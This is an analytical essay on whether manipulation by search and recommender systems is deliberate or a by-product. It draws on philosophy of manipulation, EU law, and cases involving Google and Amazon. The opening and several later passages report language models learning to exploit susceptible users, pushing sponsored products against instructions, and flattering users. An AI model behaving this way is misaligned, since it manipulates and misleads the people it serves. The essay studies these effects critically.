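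But understanding people better makes it easier to exploit them. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiments identified susceptible users, and its training rewarded it for exploiting them. Clear instructions don't always prevent this. When Wu, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Several other models did favour the customer more when given this instruction.

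The reward also has to reflect what helps people. Someone who is sure that only their tablets work may give a thumbs-down to the answer that would end their headaches. A company could ask some users a month later whether their headaches had improved, and train the assistant on their replies. This would produce far less data than instant ratings and take much longer. Headaches also get better or worse for other reasons, so the company would need to compare randomly chosen groups given different advice.

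## What separates a by-product of optimisation from deliberate manipulation?

A language model that learned from user ratings to flatter people could write exactly the same reply as one that its company had told to flatter them. Search results can also look the same whether or not anyone planned their effect. Suppose a search company gives more weight to long clicks, where the user stays on the page, and a page about tumours moves from third place to first for people who search about headaches. Some of them become frightened and start reading about rarer diseases. An engineer may have planned this, or nobody at the company may know about it. Whether the unplanned case counts as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent, and philosophers disagree about that.

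### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to understand their own decision. A doctor's ad on a health website is usually fine by this standard, but it becomes manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the ad targets people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

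The ranking change is hidden, since someone reading the tumour page can't tell that it ranks first because of other people's fear. But it isn't manipulation on this account unless somebody intended the influence. Susser and colleagues also think manipulation does some harm even when it leaves people better off, because they no longer decide for reasons they recognise as their own. A company that secretly steered someone to a page that ended their headaches would still need to justify doing so.

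The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that this definition requires an agent who intentionally influences someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists manipulative tactics such as exaggerating the advantages of a choice or inducing an emotion that makes the choice seem more appropriate than it is. A publisher who knows that few headaches are caused by tumours, but writes a headline suggesting otherwise, is tricking readers, while the ranking system that promotes the headline isn't, because it has no view about how frightened readers should be.

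Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. People can see that a friend is making them feel guilty and still give in. If manipulation had to be hidden, victims could end it by noticing it, which would put some of the blame on those who didn't. Governments might then teach users to be more alert when they should be regulating companies. Susser and colleagues regard an open guilt trip as a failed attempt at hidden influence, but they accept that a bare warning isn't enough and people also need to know who is influencing them, how and why. The British voting experiment supports this, since a banner warning of biased results reduced the effect by less than half.

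Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk renames this the indifference view, because "careless" made manipulators sound lazy. Klenk adds that the aim can be a system's function, even if nobody intends it. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people engaged, and it doesn't choose videos in order to show people reasons for watching them, so on this view it is manipulative.

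The ranking change would also count as manipulation if managors had based it on long clicks alone. If they had also required good rater scores, the company would have shown some concern for people's reasons, because raters judge whether a page would help. To gauge this concern, Klenk suggests asking whether designers would have chosen a feature even if it didn't reveal any reasons to users. A drawback of the indifference view is that it's broad enough to include many ordinary sales and many things parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation isn't always wrong, but that makes calling something manipulative a much weaker criticism.

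Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson have a narrower account of manipulation that also does not require intent, which they summarise in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds a system to show people interesting videos. The system learns to show extremist propaganda and gun ads, because both the people who like the propaganda and the people who fear it keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, yet the viewers seem to have been manipulated.

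Dropping the requirement of intent without replacing it would count too much as manipulation, though. Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who is three months sober and is overcome by a desire to get drunk when he sees a stranger who looks like a former drinking partner. The stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore require that the influence bypass rational decision-making, and also that this effect help to explain why the behaviour exists. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, but the propaganda is on the screen partly because of what it does to viewers.

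Here is how the four accounts would probably classify some invented cases:

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference | Pepp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer secretly promotes the tumour page to frighten people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The page rises because frightened people stay on it, and nobody at the company knows | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A calm, accurate page rises only because people stay on it | No | No | Yes | No |
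| A bug puts the tumour page first for a day | No | No | No | No |

The accounts split evenly on whether the second case, the by-product, counts as manipulation. Those that don't require intent are more useful for finding problems, because a company can test why a page ranks where it does without knowing what anyone intended. Those that do require it are closer to what people usually mean when they accuse someone of manipulation.

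### One ranking change on four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes that definitions of manipulation draw on, rather than choosing a single definition. The axes are incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and each can be applied to the ranking change.

The ranking system has an incentive to frighten people if fear makes them stay longer. The company could check by comparing frightening pages with calm ones that raters consider equally useful. Manipulative behaviour can also arise without an incentive, since a language model can learn it just by imitating the text it was trained on.

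Intent, as Carroll and colleagues use the word, means that the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect its objective. It doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible. One definition they discuss, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions:

1. The system could have acted differently.
2. It can observe whether the result happens.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
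4. The result benefits it.

A system that predicts long clicks and sorts pages by them comes close to meeting these conditions for long clicks, but it doesn't meet them for fear, which it neither measures nor predicts. So even if we say it intends to keep people reading, we can't say it intends to frighten them.

Covertness is a matter of degree. Most people know that a search engine ranks pages, but few know that time spent on a page may affect its position. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. They add that a search engine can have coercive power over people who depend on it, because it can hide some of their options. Covertness is also hard to measure, since asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

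To measure harm, the company has to decide what to compare the change with. It could keep some users on the old ranking and contact both groups a month later. If 6% of those on the new ranking were still worried about a tumour, compared with 4% of those on the old one, the change would have left 2 more people in every 100 worried. But it might also have led a few people to find a real tumour sooner, and someone would have to decide how much that mattered. Treating all influence as manipulation would avoid such judgements, but it would count software that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning as manipulative.

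### Four grades of deliberateness

The intent axis describes the software, so it leaves out what people at the company knew and wanted. Their role in a harmful effect can be sorted into four grades. These grades aren't an established scale and don't come from the philosophers above or the law.

| Grade | Who knew | Who chose the metric, and why | What they did on discovery | If the metric changes |
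|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unforeseen by-product | Nobody at the company | Engineers, to measure usefulness | Looked for a fix | The effect should fade |
| 2. By-product discovered and kept | Someone with the power to stop it | Engineers, to measure usefulness | Left it alone | The effect should fade |
| 3. Objective weighted towards the company | The people who set the weight | Managers, to benefit the company | Accepted it as a cost | It should fade once the weight is gone |
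| 4. Instruction to produce an outcome | Whoever gave the instruction | Whoever wanted the outcome, if they used a metric at all | Had nothing to discover | It may continue |

The best evidence for the first grade is a launch report that gives another reason for the change, earlier messages that don't mention the effect, and a quick correction afterwards. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users mostly fits this pattern, although some testers had felt the model was slightly off.

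The second grade requires proof that someone understood the effect, could have fixed it and decided not to. Bing's faulty experiment would have met this standard if managers had understood why revenue rose and had kept the bug. Delay alone is weak evidence, because a fix can take months or cause harm elsewhere. Ignorance can also be deliberate. Carroll and colleagues point out that executives may withhold funding from research that threatens profits. If a company cancelled a study of anxious users just before the results came in, investigators should ask why before they accept that the effect was unforeseen.

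For the third grade, investigators would look for a term in the objective that represents the company's benefit. Suppose a shop ranks headache tablets by

score = relevance + *w* × extra profit in cents

One brand of tablets has a relevance of 0.80 and brings no extra profit, while another has a relevance of 0.70 and brings an extra 5 cents. The more profitable brand comes first only when *w*, the weight on profit, is above 0.02. Ranking the tablets again with *w* set to zero would show how much that weight affects the order, but it wouldn't prove that customers lose, because the two brands might work equally well.

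An instruction specifies the outcome, such as always listing the shop's own tablets first. If engineers implement it as a fixed rule, those tablets stay at the top even when *w* is set to zero. However, a by-product can also persist after the metric changes. Google's click table keeps old clicks for months, and people on X kept following the accounts they had found through its algorithm. A fair test would therefore use fresh click records and new users as well as a new metric.

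A higher grade means that an effect was more deliberate, not that it was worse. Google's engineers deliberately set up a box that offers help to people who may be suicidal, so the box belongs in the fourth grade. An unforeseen by-product could hurt far more people than a dishonest instruction does. A by-product moves from the first grade to the second when someone who could fix it understands it and decides to leave it alone.

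### Aiming the same method on purpose

Engineers can also carry out an instruction through the metric the system optimises. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) started from the simulation in which a program rewarded only for clicks learned to polarise people. Sparr wanted to know whether someone could produce such an effect on purpose.

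Sparr built a simulated news feed in which users' political opinions could shift, and trained three systems with the same learning method. The first earned a point for every click, the second only for clicks on extreme articles, and the third only for clicks on moderate ones. The second system moved opinions towards the extremes, and the third moved them towards the centre. The first also drew opinions into clusters, although it was not instructed to do so.

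| Rewarded for | Share of articles clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Any click | 60% | 15% |
| Clicks on extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| Clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

Someone who saw only these figures could hardly tell the two systems apart. To identify the deliberate one, they would need to see the reward and find out who wrote it and why. The effect should also fade if the company goes back to rewarding every click, so the metric test can't always separate the fourth grade from the others.

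Sparr's simulation, like the earlier ones, has the effect on users built into its rules. Sparr says the thesis doesn't prove that anyone is doing this or that current systems could. The two aimed systems also needed more training than the first.

### Does it matter that the company chose the objective?

Calling the result a by-product can sound like an excuse, because the company chose to count long clicks, approved the ranking change and profited from it. Some readers might therefore want to reject these distinctions altogether.

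People who choose an objective don't necessarily intend everything that follows from it. A doctor who recommends ibuprofen for headaches doesn't intend the near-daily headaches that taking it for months can cause, and would change the advice after learning about them. The remedy also depends on the degree of intent. A better metric and closer monitoring can fix a by-product, but they won't stop a manager who wants a particular page at the top.

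The objection is right that a lack of intent doesn't remove responsibility. The doctor ought to know about the risk and warn the patient. Lawyers distinguish recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, from negligence, which is failing to take reasonable care. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators don't have to be aware of any intention to manipulate, and that it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about how to achieve it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes manipulators as negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons, and concludes that manipulation can be unintentional.

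The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for negligence in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that following up users for a month costs $1 million, and that a ranking change has a 2% chance of leaving 50 million people worse off by $2 each. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million, so the company should do the study.

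Google couldn't reasonably do this for every change. It released about 3,600 changes in 2019, and studying each one at $1 million would have cost about $3.6 billion. Most changes carry much less risk, so the formula supports careful studies of only a few, such as those that affect health searches. Under the formula, small losses also matter when enough people suffer them.

Negligence depends on what a company could have foreseen, and that changes as companies learn from one another's mistakes. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a company launching a new chatbot can foresee problems because earlier chatbots had well-known faults. Microsoft, for example, withdrew Tay within 24 hours in 2016 after it began producing Nazi propaganda, and later chatbots have also had well-known problems. A company that released a flattering model today would likewise have a weaker excuse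 than OpenAI had in April 2025.

A company that makes thousands of changes can expect some of them to hurt someone, even though it can't predict which, so it has reason to keep checking for harm after a launch as well as before. Pepp and colleagues also place the responsibility on companies. They say a company must take appropriate precautions before releasing an algorithm, whatever its individual engineers intended.

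### How EU law treats intent

Legal systems differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. In financial markets, according to Carroll and colleagues, the United States requires intent and the United Kingdom doesn't. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, though courts still treat it as important evidence.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and the ban has applied since February 2025. An earlier draft from the European Parliament, quoted by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, covered techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. The adopted text also covers both. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system falls under the ban if:

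- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" makes it less clear how the ban applies to by-products. Franklin and colleagues suggest judging purpose by the system's behaviour, so a system could have a purpose that its designers didn't. Under the Act's introductory recitals, the company need not intend to cause significant harm, but intent can't be presumed when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. A company that discovered an effect and kept it would struggle to use that defence.

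The ranking change would probably escape the ban, because a few anxious evenings are unlikely to count as significant harm. Krook says the Act covers harms that build up over time, but doubts it will prevent the harm that months of conversation with a chatbot can do. Franklin and colleagues see another gap, since the ban concerns behaviour and doesn't mention preferences. A feed could give someone a taste for sensational stories that affects their decisions only much later. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a hand-written instruction to put one page first might fall outside it.

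The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, relies less on bans. Its definition of a recommender system includes the ordering of search results. Online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version of their recommender systems that doesn't use profiles of individual people. Google Search and Bing are both in this group. This option wouldn't help with the tumour page if it ranked first for everyone.

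The duty to assess risks is more relevant to by-products, because it covers harm whether or not anyone intended it. These companies must examine the actual and foreseeable harm that their services, including the design of their algorithms, cause to public health, elections and people's physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing how they rank results, and pay for independent audits.

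They must also keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years. If an assessment recorded that ranking by long clicks was frightening people who had headaches, the company could no longer say the effect was unforeseen, and investigators could check what the company did next.

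## Which documented cases were deliberate?

Companies rarely publish what their managers knew about a ranking change, so outsiders usually can't tell a deliberate decision from an unforeseen side effect. Lawsuits, regulators and a newspaper have revealed some of this information in three cases: Google's response to weak search revenue in 2019, Google's treatment of its own services, and Amazon's product search.

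### Google's revenue emergency

Google's executives were uneasy about growth before the emergency began. In October 2018, Carlos Kirjner, a finance executive, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of ads, exchanged emails about the next year's plan (Kirjner and Raghavan, 2018). Kirjner took Raghavan to be warning that Google was pushing for revenue harder than it could sustain. A week later, Ben Gomes, then the head of search, told two colleagues in an email about a *Wired* article that growth was right but that turning it into a benefit for users had to come first (Gomes, 2018).

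By February 2019, searches were well below forecast, particularly on desktop computers. Two ads executives, Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem. In their announcement, which Fisher forwarded to Gomes in *search revenue code yellow* (2019), they also blamed late launches of new ad features and weak demand from some advertisers. The code yellow would last until revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the year's launches were on track.

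Dischler and Venkataraman asked the recipients not to share the message widely, partly because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue. An engineer adjusting a ranking signal that month might therefore not have known about the emergency, even if a manager had set their target because of it.

### Why better search can mean fewer queries

In the first week of February 2019, Gomes discussed pressure from the finance department with Nick Fox, the search team's head of product, and Shashi Thakur, who led much of its engineering, in an email chain titled *Getting ridiculous*. Finance wanted the search team to raise its targets for daily users by a few million, to match the assumptions behind the sales quotas. Thakur replied that the team had no control it could adjust to produce a precise number of users.

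Fox compared search to a factory, where revenue is price times quantity. The ads team controlled the price (what Google earned from each query) and felt that the search team was doing too little to raise the quantity (the number of queries). Fox still thought the search team's approach was the right one. The ads team's approach had brought strong revenue growth, but also two and a half screens of ads on some phone searches.

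Thakur pointed out that good search could lower the number of queries. Thakur compared search to a mall where the aim is for people to come back often but finish each errand quickly, so they might look at fewer products per visit, and expected this approach to be worthwhile over time. But the team couldn't fine-tune the number of queries without giving up its work on making searches efficient. Bing had run into the same conflict by accident, when a bug made its results worse and people searched more.

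One proposed goal for 2019 was a 2% increase in commercial queries, the ones people make when they are thinking of buying something. Fox suggested that work needn't count against the goal if it reduced queries by making searches more efficient. Thakur objected that the product and the user were the same.

Suppose one team adds a reminder to resume an earlier shopping search, which raises queries by 2%, while another helps people find products faster, which lowers queries by 3%. Queries fall by about 1%, but Google would have met its goal under Fox's rule because only the first team's work would count toward it, although the second team's work may have helped users more.

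The number soon came off the list of company-wide goals because a colleague was afraid that it would leak and raise investors' expectations. Thakur still wanted an internal goal that included query growth.

Gomes ended the email chain by agreeing with Thakur that search was "getting too close to the money". Gomes thought it was good to aspire to more queries and users, and fine to help investigate why queries were being lost. But Gomes didn't think the search team should be helping with lost revenue, and worried that growth was all anyone was thinking about.

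### The options Gomes wrote down

The code yellow ended after seven weeks. According to testimony in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Raghavan told Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had solved the revenue problem, meaning Google had earned more from each thousand queries. But query volume was still weak, and Raghavan thought the rest of the year would need "drastic steps on the query side".

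Gomes drafted an annoyed reply with examples of how Google could easily increase queries for a while in ways that hurt users. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* lists his examples, which were turning off spelling correction, turning off ranking improvements and putting suggestions for narrower searches all over the page. Without spelling correction, someone who mistypes "ibuprofen" may have to search twice. Gomes wrote that the company should discuss this approach if it wanted to take it. Zitron's *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, a fierce attack on Raghavan, quotes Gomes as "deeply deeply uncomfortable" with the idea.

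The draft also warned that queries would "have a subtly bad effect as a launch metric", even if Google decided not to do the bad things. A by-product can arise this way without an instruction. Suppose engineers test two page layouts that raters like equally, but people need 1% more queries with one of them. A manager with a query target would have a reason to pick that layout. Nobody would have decided to waste users' time, and the manager might believe that people were searching more because they liked the page.

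At the trial in 2023, Gomes testified that the harmful options were "things that we would never do" and that the draft was a way of venting annoyance. Gomes didn't believe it had gone to Raghavan. Google called Gomes as its own witness, which is a reason for some caution about the testimony. But the draft supports it, because Gomes wrote it more than four years before the trial, as a reply to Raghavan, and used it to argue against a query target. The draft is strong evidence of what Gomes thought as head of search, but much weaker evidence of what other executives would have accepted.

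### What replaced the query count

Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed on a different metric, semantic user needs, or SUNs. It groups similar queries from one visit and counts them once. Typing "costume" and then "Halloween costume" counts as one need, and then looking for a restaurant could count as a second. Gomes testified that the new metric should rise when Google serves more kinds of need, even if the number of queries falls.

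This removes the reward for making people repeat themselves, so turning off spelling correction would no longer help. But it leaves the reward for creating new worries. If a page about tumours leads the person with headaches to look up three rarer diseases, the system might count those as three more needs.

### Would Google undo an improvement?

In spring 2019, Google executives were considering whether to reverse a change to the Chrome browser's address bar. The change, made about seven months earlier, had made the bar easier to use but reduced the number of searches, or search query volume (SQV). On 3 May, Dischler (2019), in *Important SQV Update*, asked colleagues how badly they wanted to meet the quarter's numbers.

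Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that they all agreed removing the change would be worse for users. When an experiment removed it for some people, they noticed and called it a bug. Fox agreed that the new version was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's experience of Chrome, and the revenue at stake was large. Sabharwal proposed other ways to increase queries, including showing more suggested searches in the address bar and moving them closer to the top.

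Dischler thought these wouldn't be enough and asked again about going back. Google risked missing investors' expectations for a second quarter, and he mentioned what another fall in the share price would do to morale. He also didn't want the message to be that they were doing it "because the Ads team needs revenue".

If Google had gone ahead, this would have been a clear case of managers accepting harm to users to benefit the company, because they knew the old version was worse and had experimental data on how many searches it would bring in. The emails end before a decision, so they are evidence only that executives seriously considered going ahead. Sabharwal's resistance also shows that Google's managers didn't all want the same thing.

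The same email mentions a new mobile layout, due by the end of May, that would be "very revenue positive". Zitron notes that Google redesigned its mobile results that month and replaced the green labels on ads with small black ones. Dischler didn't describe the layout, so it may not be the one Google launched. If it was, the timing would matter, because people can only learn to ignore ads they recognise.

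### Does Google's denial answer the emails?

A Google spokesperson said during the trial that the company's ads systems don't affect organic results, and Google repeated this in a 2024 statement that Search Engine Roundtable published. Zitron's *In Response To Google* quotes Dischler's testimony that the search team takes no data from the ads team for ranking. Gomes gave a slightly different account, answering no when asked whether Google generally keeps the search and ads sides of the business separate. Advertisers can't buy a better place in the organic results, but both teams work on the same results page.

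The denial is credible about direct influence, since none of these emails describes an ads system changing the order of organic results. But the executives were arguing about indirect influence, in which a revenue target leads to a query target, and that target affects which changes Google releases. The ranking program could use no ads data and still result from choices that favoured revenue.

Zitron goes further and suggests that Google undid some of its protections against poor pages in March 2019 to bring in more queries. He points to a large ranking update about a week before the code yellow ended, in which 75% of the sites that gained had lost from updates in 2018. Google called this "baseless speculation", and Zitron admits he is guessing about the motive. The sites could also have recovered because Google corrected an earlier mistake, so the pattern fits either explanation.

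The 2% goal is the closest thing in this case to an objective weighted towards the company. Managers wanted it for revenue, and the people responsible for search told them how it could conflict with good results. But the emails don't show that it made any ranking worse. The harmful options in Gomes's draft would have required an instruction, and there is no evidence that anyone gave one.

### Google Shopping

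Intent is easier to show when a company favours its own services, because somebody has to design the box that displays them and decide where it goes. In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its price-comparison service, Google Shopping. Rival price-comparison services depended heavily on visitors from Google's search results.

The Commission objected to the combination of two practices. Google showed its own service in a prominent box with pictures and prices, usually at or near the top of the page. Its ranking algorithms also demoted rival comparison sites, so that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page. Google didn't apply those demotions to its own service.

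The demotions alone could have been an unintended effect of a rule against unoriginal pages, since comparison sites copy much of their text from shops. Such a rule can help users, who don't need ten copies of the same description. But Google deliberately exempted its own comparison service, which had the same kind of content.

Google said it was trying to show people products they could buy because it thought they preferred those to links to more comparison pages. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021 and took into account that Google had acted intentionally rather than negligently. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

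The ruling doesn't establish that Google meant to give anyone worse results. Under EU competition law, a company can abuse a dominant position without intending to, although intent can affect the fine. The courts were also judging harm to competition, and a company can intend to favour its own service while believing that users will be better off.

### The 2026 decision

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, avoids much of the argument about whether a platform acted on purpose. It bars these platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google Search had broken this rule.

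*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) lists the services involved. Six help people find something to buy or somewhere to go: product listings, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The other three are translation, sports information and games. The Commission did not include AI Overviews in its finding.

The Commission used a three-part test:

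1. Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

None of these steps depends on what anyone intended. Investigators can apply the test by examining the page and how Google puts it together. A box counts as a separate service if, for example, it lets people compare offers and start a purchase without leaving the results page, or if Google fills it from a selected group of suppliers instead of searching the whole web.

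Fault does matter for the penalty. The Act allows the Commission to fine a company that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission must show at least a lack of care, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone planned the result. The fine for search was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The legal maximum is 10%. Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition* gives a higher total because it includes a fine the Commission imposed the same day over Google's app store.

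The Commission ordered Google to stop favouring these services and explain how it would comply. The company had 60 days to fix search or face possible further penalties. Google had argued that the changes it made by March 2024 already met the law, and it had made no further changes by its next report a year later. It also disputed the fairness of the procedure. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported in September that Google had appealed against a separate order under the same Act.

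One of the boxes shows how Google can favour its own service without necessarily harming users. When someone types "play solitaire", Google offers a game it wrote itself, with a button to start playing. The favouring is deliberate, since people at Google built the game and put it there. Other websites lose a visitor, but the user may have got exactly what they wanted.

### Did Google's own content serve people worse?

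Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues tested this for local searches in *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?*, first released in 2015. Google often answered these searches with a box showing a map, a list of businesses and its own users' reviews. The researchers made a version of the box that used Google's ordinary ranking to choose material from across the web, including other review sites, and randomly showed people either that version or Google's.

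People were roughly 40% more likely to click on the box when it drew on the wider web. In another test, where only the number of reviews varied, people clicked more when a business had more reviews. This suggests that Google was giving up something users valued when it left out other sites' reviews.

The comparison is useful because the alternative came from Google's own ranking, not from the researchers' opinion of which reviews were best. However, several of the researchers worked for Yelp, a review site that competes with Google and had complained about it to regulators. The experiment also measured clicks on test pages, which are weak evidence of whether people ended up with a better dentist or dinner.

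In economic models, owning a service can lead a search engine to treat users either better or worse, and this experiment is evidence of worse treatment in one kind of search. It isn't evidence about flights, translation, or Google's results in 2026, and it doesn't show that managers knew people preferred the other version. To place that harm on the scale, investigators would need to know whether Google had run a similar test and what it did with the result.

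### How Amazon could rank by profit without a profit signal

In September 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had changed its product search in ways that favoured items more profitable to the company, including its own brands. People who had worked on the project told the newspaper that retail executives wanted profit to count in the ranking, while some search engineers thought this would betray customers. Amazon's lawyers reportedly rejected a plan to add profit directly to the ranking because it could cause trouble with competition regulators.

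According to the report, engineers then looked for other measures that correlated with profit and checked whether adding them made the results more profitable. Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It said it showed products customers would want, whoever made them, and that it considered long-term profitability when testing new features but didn't decide on that measure alone.

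Both accounts could be literally true. The formula could contain no profit figure even though the company had chosen its signals partly by their effect on profit. Suppose Amazon is considering three new signals, with these invented test results:

| Possible signal | Change in customer satisfaction | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| Few complaints about quality | +0.3% | −0.2% |
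| Sold in large packs | 0 | +0.4% |

A company that cared only about customers would add the first two signals, while one that cared only about profit would add the first and third. Both could honestly say that customers like the first, fast delivery. The best evidence of the profit-seeking company's motive would be that it tested the signal about complaints and left it out, but an outsider who obtained the finished formula would not see that.

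Investigators also couldn't expose the company's interest by setting the weight on profit to zero, because the formula wouldn't have one. They could remove fast delivery from the formula, but that would also remove something that helps customers.

Measures that correlate with profit are ambiguous because the same choice can serve two purposes. An engineer might add delivery speed to the formula because it helps customers, and a manager might approve it because it raises profit, without either knowing the other's reason. The clearest sign of intent in the newspaper's account is the sequence of events. If people proposed using profit, learned that it was legally risky and then searched for substitutes, they intended the effect on profit. The substitutes would then belong with objectives weighted towards the company, even though the formula didn't include profit itself. Whether customers were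 worse off is a separate question, which the newspaper didn't settle.

### Amazon's search ads

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 for illegally maintaining a monopoly. They claim that Amazon replaced useful organic results with ads and deliberately allowed more irrelevant ads. According to the complaint, Amazon's staff called the irrelevant ads "defects", and its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the advertising revenue was worth more than the lost sales.

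If the FTC proves this, it will be better evidence of a deliberate trade than anything in the Google emails. Staff calling the ads "defects" would show that they knew the ads were poor, and Bezos's instruction would show that someone who could have stopped the ads chose to have more. Google's 2020 experiment measured a similar trade of quality for revenue, but measuring the trade doesn't show that Google decided to make it.

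The FTC also claims that Amazon favours its own products in search over ones it knows are better. Amazon says the lawsuit is wrong on the facts and the law. In 2024, Judge John Chun dismissed some of the states' claims but let the main federal ones go ahead, and the court set the trial for February 2027. He decided only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened, so his ruling adds no evidence about what Bezos said or why.

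### What outsiders could not have learned

Anyone could see Google's shopping box or count the ads on an Amazon page. Rivals could measure how many visitors they lost, and researchers could test an alternative version of a results page. But outsiders couldn't have discovered the proposed 2% query goal, or that executives had discussed making Chrome worse to get more searches.

These discussions became public only because of the lawsuit against Google. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) lists Dischler's email about Chrome as posted on 27 September 2023 and Gomes's draft on 2 November, both more than four years after the events. The public copy of Dischler's email still has the revenue figures blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how much money Google's executives were weighing against a worse product.

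Court disclosure also depends on what people wrote down and kept. Tech Oversight's *Google Disrespecting The Courts* (2023), a summary by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, describes the Justice Department's accusation that Google let internal chats auto-delete after 24 hours even when it expected a lawsuit. The department said Google had urged employees to discuss sensitive subjects in those chats. If so, some of the frankest conversations may be missing from the surviving record, and the lack of written instructions is weaker evidence that none were given.

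Regulators can ask for information without waiting for a trial. The European Commission sent Alphabet four formal requests between May and August 2024. The 153-page decision it later published, with confidential passages removed, explains in detail how some of the boxes work. For Amazon's ranking, the most useful records would show which signals the company tested and rejected, and why, but it doesn't have to publish those.
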